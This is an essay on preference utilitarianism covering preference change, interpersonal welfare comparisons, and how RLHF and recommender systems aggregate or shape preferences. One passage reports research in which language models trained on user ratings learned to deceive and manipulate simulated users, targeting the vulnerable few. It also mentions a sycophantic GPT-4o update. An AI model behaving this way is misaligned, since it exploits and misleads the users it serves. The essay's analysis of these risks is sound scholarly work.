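People also care about which preferences they have. Voorhoeve argues in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* that this concern is part of being committed to anything. Someone who loves his partner wants to go on loving her, and takes steps to make sure he does. If he ranked his possible preferences only by how easily he could satisfy them, he would not be devoted to her in the ordinary sense.

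Voorhoeve's main example is a struggling artist who could go to business school, lose his interest in art and become a successful banker. By his present values, his life as an artist scores 0.8 and life as a banker with a banker's tastes scores 0.3. If he became a banker, he would score that life at 1.

If we judge each life by the preferences he would have in it, he should go to business school, and anything that helps him stay devoted to art benefits him only if it leaves him more satisfied. By his present preferences, he would be badly off as a banker however much he valued that life. Weighting his preferences by how long he has them doesn't avoid the difficulty. If he spent thirty years as an artist and then ten as a banker, evening classes in art appreciation would count as improving his life as a banker even though he saw no value in them. Pettigrew's average has the same problem if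 it gives much weight to values he lost long ago.

Voorhoeve concludes that a public standard of welfare should be a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, and the means to keep or develop the values they want. Such a list would ignore some of what the artist and the banker care about. But he argues that every measure of preference satisfaction does this too once preferences change, so preferencists can't claim to respect each person's own view completely.

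Being glad of a choice afterwards can be weak evidence that it was a good one. *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman, 2009) gives the example of parents who could have their baby's deafness cured. They reason that if they don't, they will come to love the deaf adult their child becomes and will be glad of their choice, so they shouldn't cure it. But parents who chose the cure would presumably also love their child and be glad. Their gladness would come from an attachment that grew after the choice.

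### Changing the preference instead of the world

Zinke would sometimes change a preference rather than the world. If a teenager longs to be a pop star but can't sing, her parents could encourage an interest in painting. But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes every unsatisfied preference and gives people the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. For example, if the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will passionately want it to be even. The machine gives people the most preference satisfaction they could have, so preference utilitarians seem obliged to plug everyone in.

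A preference against tampering doesn't protect people's other preferences, because the machine can change it first. Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy existing preferences where we can and change them only where we can't. She doubts that preference utilitarians can justify this rule, because the natural justification is that people should shape their own preferences, and preference utilitarianism values only their satisfaction.

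Parfit imagines telling someone that he is about to make her life go better by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injections are neither pleasant nor painful, and she will always have plenty of the drug. If we judge her life by the sum of her satisfied desires, it has improved enormously, yet it seems at best no better than before.

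Parfit suggested counting only "global" preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. Most people would rather not be addicts, even though addiction would give them more satisfied desires. His suggestion deals with the drug as he described it, but a stronger drug could also make someone prefer the addict's life as a whole. We would then have to decide whether her earlier or her later global preference counts.

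The philosopher Christoph Fehige proposed a more radical answer, antifrustrationism, in 1998. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad, but a satisfied one is no better than no preference at all. Suppose we paint a tree in Sydney red and give a woman a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Fehige thought this would do her no good. The addict likewise gains nothing by acquiring and satisfying a new desire each morning.

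Antifrustrationism gives no reason to create new desires, but it still gives a reason to delete old ones. If the teenager would never become a pop star, a pill that erased her ambition would prevent a lot of frustration. So on Fehige's view, only half of what Zinke's machine does is wrong, and people who have lowered their hopes to fit their circumstances get no special protection.

A well-known objection concerns people who don't yet exist. Suppose someone would have ten thousand satisfied preferences and one mildly frustrated one. Her satisfied preferences count for zero and the frustrated one counts against her life, so it would be better if she never existed. Fehige accepted this. Once she exists, she wouldn't necessarily be better off dead, because death would frustrate her wish to live. But the theory does imply that, leaving aside the effects on others, nobody should have a child who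 would ever want something and not get it, and most people would sooner reject the theory than accept that. If we instead let each new satisfied preference add a little value, enough injections could again make up for almost any loss.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, points to another mistake in the argument that the drug does her good. In his example, drinking whisky today makes a person want whisky more tomorrow. Two utility functions represent her preferences between whisky and bread tomorrow equally well. One multiplies tomorrow's whisky by today's whisky, then adds tomorrow's bread. The other divides tomorrow's bread by today's whisky, then adds tomorrow's whisky.

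| Whisky today | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 glass | 1 × 3 + 4 = 7 | 3 + 4/1 = 7 |
| 2 glasses | 2 × 3 + 4 = 10 | 3 + 4/2 = 5 |

Drinking the second glass today raises the value of one utility function and lowers the value of the other, although both describe the same preferences about tomorrow. We can't tell from either function whether she is better off for having become fonder of whisky. To claim that an addict has become more satisfied, we need a way to compare the strength of her new preferences with that of her old ones, and her choices at each time don't provide it.

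### Machines that influence the preferences they serve

Recommendation systems and chatbots designed to satisfy people's preferences can also change them. Micah Carroll and colleagues modelled this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Instead of giving a person one fixed reward function, as standard models do, their model lets the reward function change at every step, and the machine's actions affect which one the person has next. Designers therefore have to decide which of the person's reward functions to use to evaluate each action.

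Suppose a news app serves a woman who gives balanced news 6 points a day and conspiracy videos 1. After a month of the videos, she would give balanced news 2 and the videos 10. Without the app, her tastes would stay as they are. The paper compares eight objectives, and this is roughly how they would work in her case:

| What the app maximises | Likely result |
|---|---|
| What she wants at each moment | It converts her, since 10 points a day soon make up for a bad month |
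| What she wants at the end, applied to the whole period | It converts her, and even the first month looks good in hindsight |
| What she wants at the start | It leaves her tastes alone, but keeps serving them if she later changes her mind for good reasons |
| What she would want at each moment without the app | It shows balanced news, but relies on a guess about how she would have developed |
| What she wants at each moment, while keeping her preferences on the course they would have taken without the app | It can't convert her, or help her to develop better tastes |
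| What she wants now, ignoring later effects | It shows balanced news, but could change her by accident if she already liked the videos |
| One set of preferences that designers treat as authoritative | It depends on whose judgement the designers trust |
| Only improvements on doing nothing that her earlier and later selves would all accept | It often does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues concluded that all eight objectives either risk encouraging influence that people wouldn't want or are too cautious, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Several of the objectives are versions of the rules for Leo's birthday. The first resembles Hare's restriction, which works well for Leo because his tastes change by themselves, but it rewards manipulation when the machine can shape his tastes. The third applies Harsanyi's rule once and never updates it.

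Broome's point applies here too. The app gains by converting her only if her 10 points after the change are worth more than her 6 points before it. If the designers rescaled her later reward function so that its top score was 5, her choices would stay the same, but the app would no longer gain by converting her. The incentive to manipulate her therefore depends partly on a scale that her preferences don't determine.

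Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a related danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to pick them out and behaved normally with the rest. The study shows what this training rewards, but because the users were simulated, it doesn't measure how much a chatbot can change a real person. Developers do train on real ratings, however. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

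The evidence on whether such systems change what people think is mixed. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it shifted what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a copy of YouTube that steered some of them towards one-sided political videos, and found only limited effects on their policy opinions. Both teams studied short exposures, and opinions about policy may be easier or harder to change than tastes or ambitions.

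A longer experiment could show how much the most cautious objective in the table would restrict a useful system. Researchers could randomly assign people to apps with different objectives for a year. They would ask participants which changes in themselves they would welcome, first at the start, then at the end of the year, and again after some months without the app. If people's earlier and later answers mostly agreed about which changes were good, a machine could help with those changes and avoid the rest. If many people came to approve of changes they had feared, and still approved months after they stopped using the app, they would be real examples of people like Voorhoeve's artist.

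Designers could not determine from the results which self to side with in those cases. They could use Pettigrew's weights to decide, but only after someone had settled how much a past self's wishes matter and how to compare the strength of those wishes with that of the present self's. That comparison is much like comparing the preferences of two different people, which preference utilitarians have to do anyway.

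## Can different people's preferences be added up?

In the dispute over the shared yard, the vegetable garden beat the lawn because Carla's utilities for them were 0.9 and 0.1. But if we divided both numbers by ten, they would describe her preferences just as well, and the lawn would win. Preference utilitarians therefore need a reason to add up different people's utilities and a way to set the size of each person's unit.

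### From agreement to a weighted sum

Harsanyi's social-aggregation theorem of 1955 gives a reason to add up people's preferences. It assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the four axioms of expected utility theory, and that the moral ranking of prospects, from best to worst overall, satisfies them too. It also assumes a Pareto principle, which says that a prospect at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. Together, these assumptions imply that the moral ranking matches a weighted sum of people's utilities.

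Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive this for two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas most and coconuts least. Ann's utility for an apple is a, which means an apple is as good for her as a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry is s, defined the same way. We want the moral value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, on a scale where giving them both bananas is worth 1 and giving them both coconuts is worth 0.

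1. Suppose Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Only Ann's fruit can then make a difference, so by the Pareto principle an apple for her is as good overall as the gamble she holds equal to it. If a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob are worth w, then an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob are worth a × w.
2. By the same reasoning, if a banana for Bob and a coconut for Ann are worth v, then a strawberry for Bob and a coconut for Ann are worth s × v.
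3. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and both of them coconuts on tails. The other gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The tosses are equally good for each of them, so they are equally good overall.
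4. Write x for the value of the apple and the strawberry together. Then 0.5x = 0.5aw + 0.5sv, so x = aw + sv.

The numbers w and v are the weights on Ann's and Bob's utilities. The sum comes from the rules of probability, as the averages did when we built a utility scale for one person, so we did not have to assume that morality involves adding.

Egalitarians can object to step 3. The toss that gives both people the fruit they like or both of them coconuts always leaves them about equally lucky, while the other toss always leaves only one of them with a coconut. Some philosophers therefore accept the Pareto principle for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the independence axiom to the moral ranking. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients who need it equally. Tossing a coin seems fairer than just giving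 the drug to one of them, but if it is equally good for either to get it, independence implies that the toss is no better. Harsanyi's defenders can say that getting the drug by a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it by favouritism. They would then have to decide which differences between outcomes matter, as Gustafsson did with the professor's contracts.

Harsanyi had reached a similar sum in 1953 with his impartial-observer theorem. He imagined an observer who has an equal chance of taking anyone's place, along with that person's tastes and circumstances. If she satisfies the four axioms and accepts each person's own preferences about what happens in that person's place, she values the apple and the strawberry at the average of the utility of having an apple as Ann and the utility of having a strawberry as Bob. Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, notes that Harsanyi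 had this idea before Rawls, who used a similar one in 1971 to argue for different principles.

Harsanyi also relied on a theorem by Marcus Fleming that involves no gambles. Fleming assumed that if a change affects only two people, whether it is an improvement does not depend on how anyone else is doing. With at least three people and some technical conditions, this assumption is also enough to make the overall good a sum of individual utilities. But Fleming's utilities are measured in steps of equal moral value, so someone has to judge which steps are morally equal before calculating the utilities.

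### How the weights decide

Suppose Ann and Bob have to choose between X, Y and Z. The last three columns show the totals when we leave their utilities unchanged, when we multiply Bob's by five, and when we multiply Ann's by five.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Equal weights | Bob × 5 | Ann × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

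Each option is best under one set of weights, although Ann's and Bob's preferences don't change. To know that Y is best, we only need to know that one unit on Bob's scale counts for between 0.57 and 2 units on Ann's. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish even that range. In the derivation, w is the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, so we have to know that value before we can know Ann's weight.

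In 1955 Harsanyi used a weaker Pareto principle, which requires only that if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, those prospects are equally good overall. Kaneko and Nzitat (2007) point out in *A Critical Consideration of Harsanyi’s Preference Utilitarianism* that some of the weights could then be zero or negative, so a moral ranking could ignore Bob or even count his gains as losses. The weights also may not be unique. If Ann and Bob had the same preferences, any positive weights would give the same ranking. We can determine everyone's weight only if each person has a preference between some two prospects that leave everyone else indifferent.

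Harsanyi compared the weights with probabilities. A rational person acts as if she assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even when she has little evidence, and he thought that a moral person likewise has to act as if she could compare people's gains. But two people could satisfy his premises and act as if they made opposite comparisons. This is a serious problem for preference utilitarians, who want the preferences of the people affected to determine what is right.

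### Whether the utilities measure wellbeing

Even with suitable weights, the sum of people's utilities may not measure their total wellbeing, because Harsanyi's utilities may reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as how much they stand to gain. Amartya Sen made this objection to Harsanyi in 1976, and Weymark stated it formally in 1991.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection by supposing that wellbeing can be measured independently of utility, and that everyone's utility is the square root of their wellbeing. Ann and Bob could have 5 units of wellbeing each, or one could have 10 and the other none. Total wellbeing is 10 either way, but total utility is about 4.5 in the equal outcome and 3.2 in the unequal one, so Harsanyi's sum favours the equal outcome. This fits prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. All Harsanyi's premises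 can hold in this case, so he needs a further argument that utility is proportional to wellbeing.

He could get one from Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that one prospect is better for a person than another if it has higher expected wellbeing. On this hypothesis, an even chance of 10 units of wellbeing or none is as good for Ann as 5 units for certain. Broome finds this implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. If equal levels of wellbeing count equally whoever has them, Harsanyi's premises imply that everyone should have the same attitude to risks with their wellbeing, and risk neutrality seems the least arbitrary attitude. But a preferencist can't easily say that a cautious person is wrong to be cautious.

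A better reply, from Broome and Hilary Greaves, is that wellbeing may have no definite units until we choose some. A box "twice the size" of another could be twice as long or have twice the volume, and we have to say which we mean. Similarly, we could decide that equal differences in utility count as equal differences in wellbeing. Utilitarianism would then be true partly because of how we chose to measure wellbeing.

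This reply suits preferencists, since it uses preferences to measure wellbeing. But preferences that don't involve gambles could also give us units. We could ask someone how many years in poor health would be as good to her as one year in good health, or whether she would rather swap a coconut for an apple than an apple for a banana. If her answers gave different numbers from her preferences among gambles, we would need a reason to trust the gambles.

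### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi proposed that we compare Ann's gains with Bob's by imagining being each of them. Someone might prefer being Ann and eating an apple to being Bob and eating a strawberry, where being Ann includes having Ann's tastes. Philosophers call this an extended preference. If everyone had the same extended preferences, the impartial observer could use them to measure everyone's wellbeing on one scale.

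Harsanyi thought that everyone has the same extended preferences, once we describe the options fully. If one person prefers a life of adventure and another a quiet life, something in their genes or experiences must have caused the difference. He thought that if we included those causes in the descriptions of the two lives, the two people would have nothing left to disagree about.

Broome objects that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. He would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and pay, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values and pay, and he expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. His career may have caused him to value knowledge, but he still values it when he thinks about lives in which he wouldn't. The two can disagree without either being irrational or misinformed, because they value different things.

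Broome also argues that agreement would not be enough. A preferencist can say that an academic life is better for Broome because he prefers it. But if an apple does more for Ann than a strawberry does for Bob, that can't be because of Broome's preferences. In *Extended preferences* (1998), he concludes that comparing people's wellbeing is incompatible with the view that we can learn about wellbeing only from preferences. He is sure that we can make such comparisons, so he takes this as a reason to reject the view.

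In *Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?* (2008), Broome argues that a utilitarian has to bring in something other than preferences at some point. Even if what is good depends on people's preferences, something has to determine how it depends on them. People may have preferences about that too, but then something has to determine how those preferences count. He thinks this addition may do little harm, unless it is a substantive claim that a person's good depends on something other than preferences. A rule that everyone's utilities should have the same range might be harmless, but a claim that health matters more than luxury would not be.

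Some philosophers doubt that extended preferences make sense. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* raises the problem that another person may have attributes we could not possibly acquire, and so can't imagine having. Greaves and Lederman think we can solve this problem. John can prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus, although he could never be either, because his preference compares two positions in the world and he doesn't have to believe he could occupy them.

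But Greaves and Lederman reject extended preferences as a basis for comparing wellbeing. They adapt Broome's example to Olga, who values an academic life, and Neil, who values a banker's. Olga may now think so little of a banker's ambitions that she wants them frustrated if she ever comes to have them. So of two lives with Neil's preferences, she prefers the one spent in a university, while Neil prefers the one spent in a bank. If Olga's view helps determine what is good for Neil, his own preferences no longer settle it.

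One way to protect Neil's authority is to require that nobody's fully informed preferences contradict the facts about who is better off. Under this requirement, if people like Olga and Neil can still disagree about whose life is better, then neither is better off. In a large population, someone will disagree with almost any comparison of this kind, so hardly any comparisons will hold. It would be circular for preferencists to reply that fully informed people would all agree because they would all know who is better off, since preferencists say that people's informed preferences are what make one person better off than another.

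### Putting everyone on one scale

Greaves and Lederman suggest two other approaches, without endorsing either. One is to treat the strength of a desire as a basic fact that we can compare between people, as we seem to when we say that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If such facts exist, they would provide the missing weights. We would still need a way to discover them, since we can't tell from choices alone whose desire is stronger.

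The other approach uses only the structure of each person's preferences. For example, we could give everyone's best option a utility of 1 and their worst a utility of 0, as in the table of X, Y and Z. But this rule treats someone with mild preferences as if she cared as much as someone desperate. It may be a fair way to divide influence, like giving everyone one vote, but we can't assume it measures who gains more.

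*The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an argument by Daniel Hausman. If we know only the order of each person's preferences, we can say that someone has their best option, their worst, or something in between, but we can't compare two people who are both in between. The post adds that people compare each other's wellbeing in everyday life, but we have little reason to think they are comparing how well preferences are satisfied. When we judge that a starving man is worse off than a disappointed millionaire, we may be thinking about hunger and pain.

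Scaling utilities by each person's best and worst options also makes the result depend on which options are on the list. Suppose we add an option W that Ann thinks is terrible. On her old scale it would score −4, so we have to compress her other utilities to fit it on the scale.

| Option | Ann before | Ann rescaled | Bob | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.7 | 1.62 |
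| Z | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| W | −4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

W has the lowest total, but adding it makes Z the best option instead of Y. Ann loses influence over the other three options because she strongly objects to W.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord have argued for giving everyone's utilities the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. This rule also chooses Y from the original list but Z once we add W. Including every possible outcome from the start would keep the list from changing, but the weight of Ann's preference between two everyday options would then depend on how much she dreads remote catastrophes.

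### Gaps, different beliefs and rankings

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that preferences are complete. Suppose Ann can't say exactly which gamble between X and Z is as good as Y, so that any utility for Y between 0.2 and 0.6 describes her preferences equally well. With equal weights, Y's total is between 0.9 and 1.3, while X and Z each have 1. Y is best if we use the top of Ann's range and worst if we use the bottom, so the sum doesn't rank Y against X and Z. Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon proved in 2015 that a version of the theorem still holds for incomplete preferences, with a set of weighted sums in place of a single one.

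The derivation also assumes that Ann and Bob agree about the probabilities. Suppose the people on their island are considering a bridge to the mainland. The bridge would bring either tourists, who would help Ann's café but ruin the peace for Bob, or lorries, which would help Bob's warehouse but drive away Ann's customers.

| What the bridge brings | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists | +1 | −2 | −1 |
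| Lorries | −2 | +1 | −1 |

In one example, a proposed bridge will bring either tourists or lorries. Ann would gain 1 unit of utility from tourists and lose 2 from lorries, and the reverse is true for Bob. Ann is 90% sure that the bridge will bring tourists, and Bob is 90% sure that it will bring lorries, so each expects a gain of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and wants it built. By the Pareto principle, building it is better, but their total utility will fall whatever happens. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. He proved in 1995 that if people differ enough in both their beliefs and their values, a moral ranking that satisfies expected utility theory can't respect every unanimous preference, unless perhaps it follows one person's preferences alone.

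In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only where people agree on the probabilities. Preference utilitarians could instead use informed preferences. If Ann and Bob had the same information and drew the same conclusions from it, at least one of them would oppose the bridge. But an official who refused to build it for that reason would be relying on his own view of the facts to overrule a request from everyone on the island.

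Another way to avoid comparing strengths of preference is to use only people's rankings, as most voting systems do. But Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive overall ranking, however people rank the options.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
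- Its ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Utilitarians can escape the theorem because they use strengths of preference as well as rankings. However, Sen showed in 1970 that strengths don't help if we can't compare one person's gains with another's. Equal ranges avoid this problem, but they break Arrow's third condition because the comparison of two options then depends on what else is on the list, as happened with W.

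### Training AI systems on many people's comparisons

Developers who train a language model on many people's comparisons of answers also combine those people's preferences, whether or not they intend to. They usually fit a single reward function to all the comparisons and treat disagreement as noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward function, this method ranks answers by their Borda count, which reflects how often people prefer each answer to the others.

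Suppose 60 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40 people rank them B, C, A. An answer gets a point each time someone ranks it above another answer.

| Answer | From the 60 | From the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count.

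A preference utilitarian need not side with the majority, but the comparisons don't tell her which answer gives the higher total:

| Possible utilities for A, B and C | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| The 60: 1, 0.9, 0. The 40: 0, 1, 0.5 | 60 | 94 |
| The 60: 1, 0.1, 0. The 40: 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 92 | 46 |

Everyone ranks the answers the same way in both rows. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that, under the usual models of choice, populations with different total utilities can produce the same comparisons even when there are only two answers.

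Siththaranjan and colleagues show why this matters with a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. If 80 students would each lose 1 unit by reading about the grants and 20 would each gain 10, mentioning them would raise the total by 120, but 80 of the 100 comparisons would favor leaving them out.

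People may also have a reason to lie about their preferences. If the 60 people who like A pretended to rank B last, A would still have 120 points, but B would fall to 80 and C would rise to only 100, leaving A with the most points. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that anyone who rates answers for a developer can have a similar incentive. They suggest estimating a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score, so that developers can see where people may disagree. Developers would still have to decide how to resolve those disagreements.

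Developers can also change the winner by accident. In the example, everyone ranks C just below B, so C might be the same answer with a typo. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. It requires a measure of how similar two answers are, and its guarantee assumes that similar answers do about equally well in comparisons. That may not be true if one of them has a typo that everyone notices. Some developers first replace people's separate judgements of each pair with the majority's choice, perhaps to clean up the data. This turns the Borda count into a rule that counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins, and A would win under that rule.

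A real reward function also has to score new answers, so it can't treat each one separately. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that if it scores answers by adding up a fixed set of features, it can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers. The training method can then violate the Pareto principle, even though Borda counts by themselves satisfy it.

*Differential Voting* (2026) shows that different training objectives correspond to different voting rules, and proposes that developers choose the rule deliberately. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, trains a model whose answers people would prefer to any other model's at least half the time. In the example, this model would always give A. If majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, it would give each answer some of the time.

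Paul Gölz and colleagues worked out how much total utility such methods could lose in the worst case. They divided the best possible total by the total a method achieves, assuming that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and used β to measure how reliably people pick the answer they prefer. For large β, this ratio can be at least about β for ordinary reward learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a ratio below about β/2, which Nash learning achieves. The worst case gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the answer she prefers doesn't show how much she prefers it.

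Asking each person for more information could help. If a group splits evenly between two answers, its members might all be indifferent, or they might form two strongly opposed camps, and one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in a population. But researchers who infer the strength of preferences from noisy choices usually assume that everyone chooses equally reliably, and their comparisons between people depend on that assumption.

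Another option is to combine preferences only among people whose preferences are similar. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, sorted people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into such groups and trained a separate reward model for each, which improved the reward models' win rates. Grouping makes sense for summaries, since different users can have different ones, but it doesn't determine whether a chatbot should help with a request that could harm other people. Someone has to choose a single policy for that, perhaps through the negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour.

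Developers also have to decide whose judgements to collect. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the pooled judgements of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not serve society's preferences. It notes that some work connecting alternatives such as Nash learning to social choice has appeared only in preprints.

### Testing how much the weights matter

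No experiment can find the right weights from people's separate preferences alone, because any positive weights are compatible with them. But researchers could measure how often the weights affect a decision. They could take real choices, such as how to allocate livers or which requests a chatbot should refuse, and estimate the utilities of the people affected. They could then calculate how far the weights can vary before a different option wins, as we did for Ann and Bob. If weights based on equal ranges, equal variances and the judgements of impartial outsiders usually led to the same choice, preference utilitarians could make many decisions without agreeing on a theory of how to compare different people's utilities.

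Researchers could also test what people are comparing when they judge that one person would gain more than another. They could tell some participants only what each person wants and how much that person would give up for it, and tell others about each person's health, pain and enjoyment as well. If participants from different backgrounds agreed when told only about preferences, that would be some evidence that people can compare strengths of preference directly. If they agreed only when also told about health, pain and enjoyment, Hausman would probably be right that ordinary comparisons are about something other than strength of preference. Preference utilitarians who relied on those comparisons would then be taking their weights from another theory of wellbeing.
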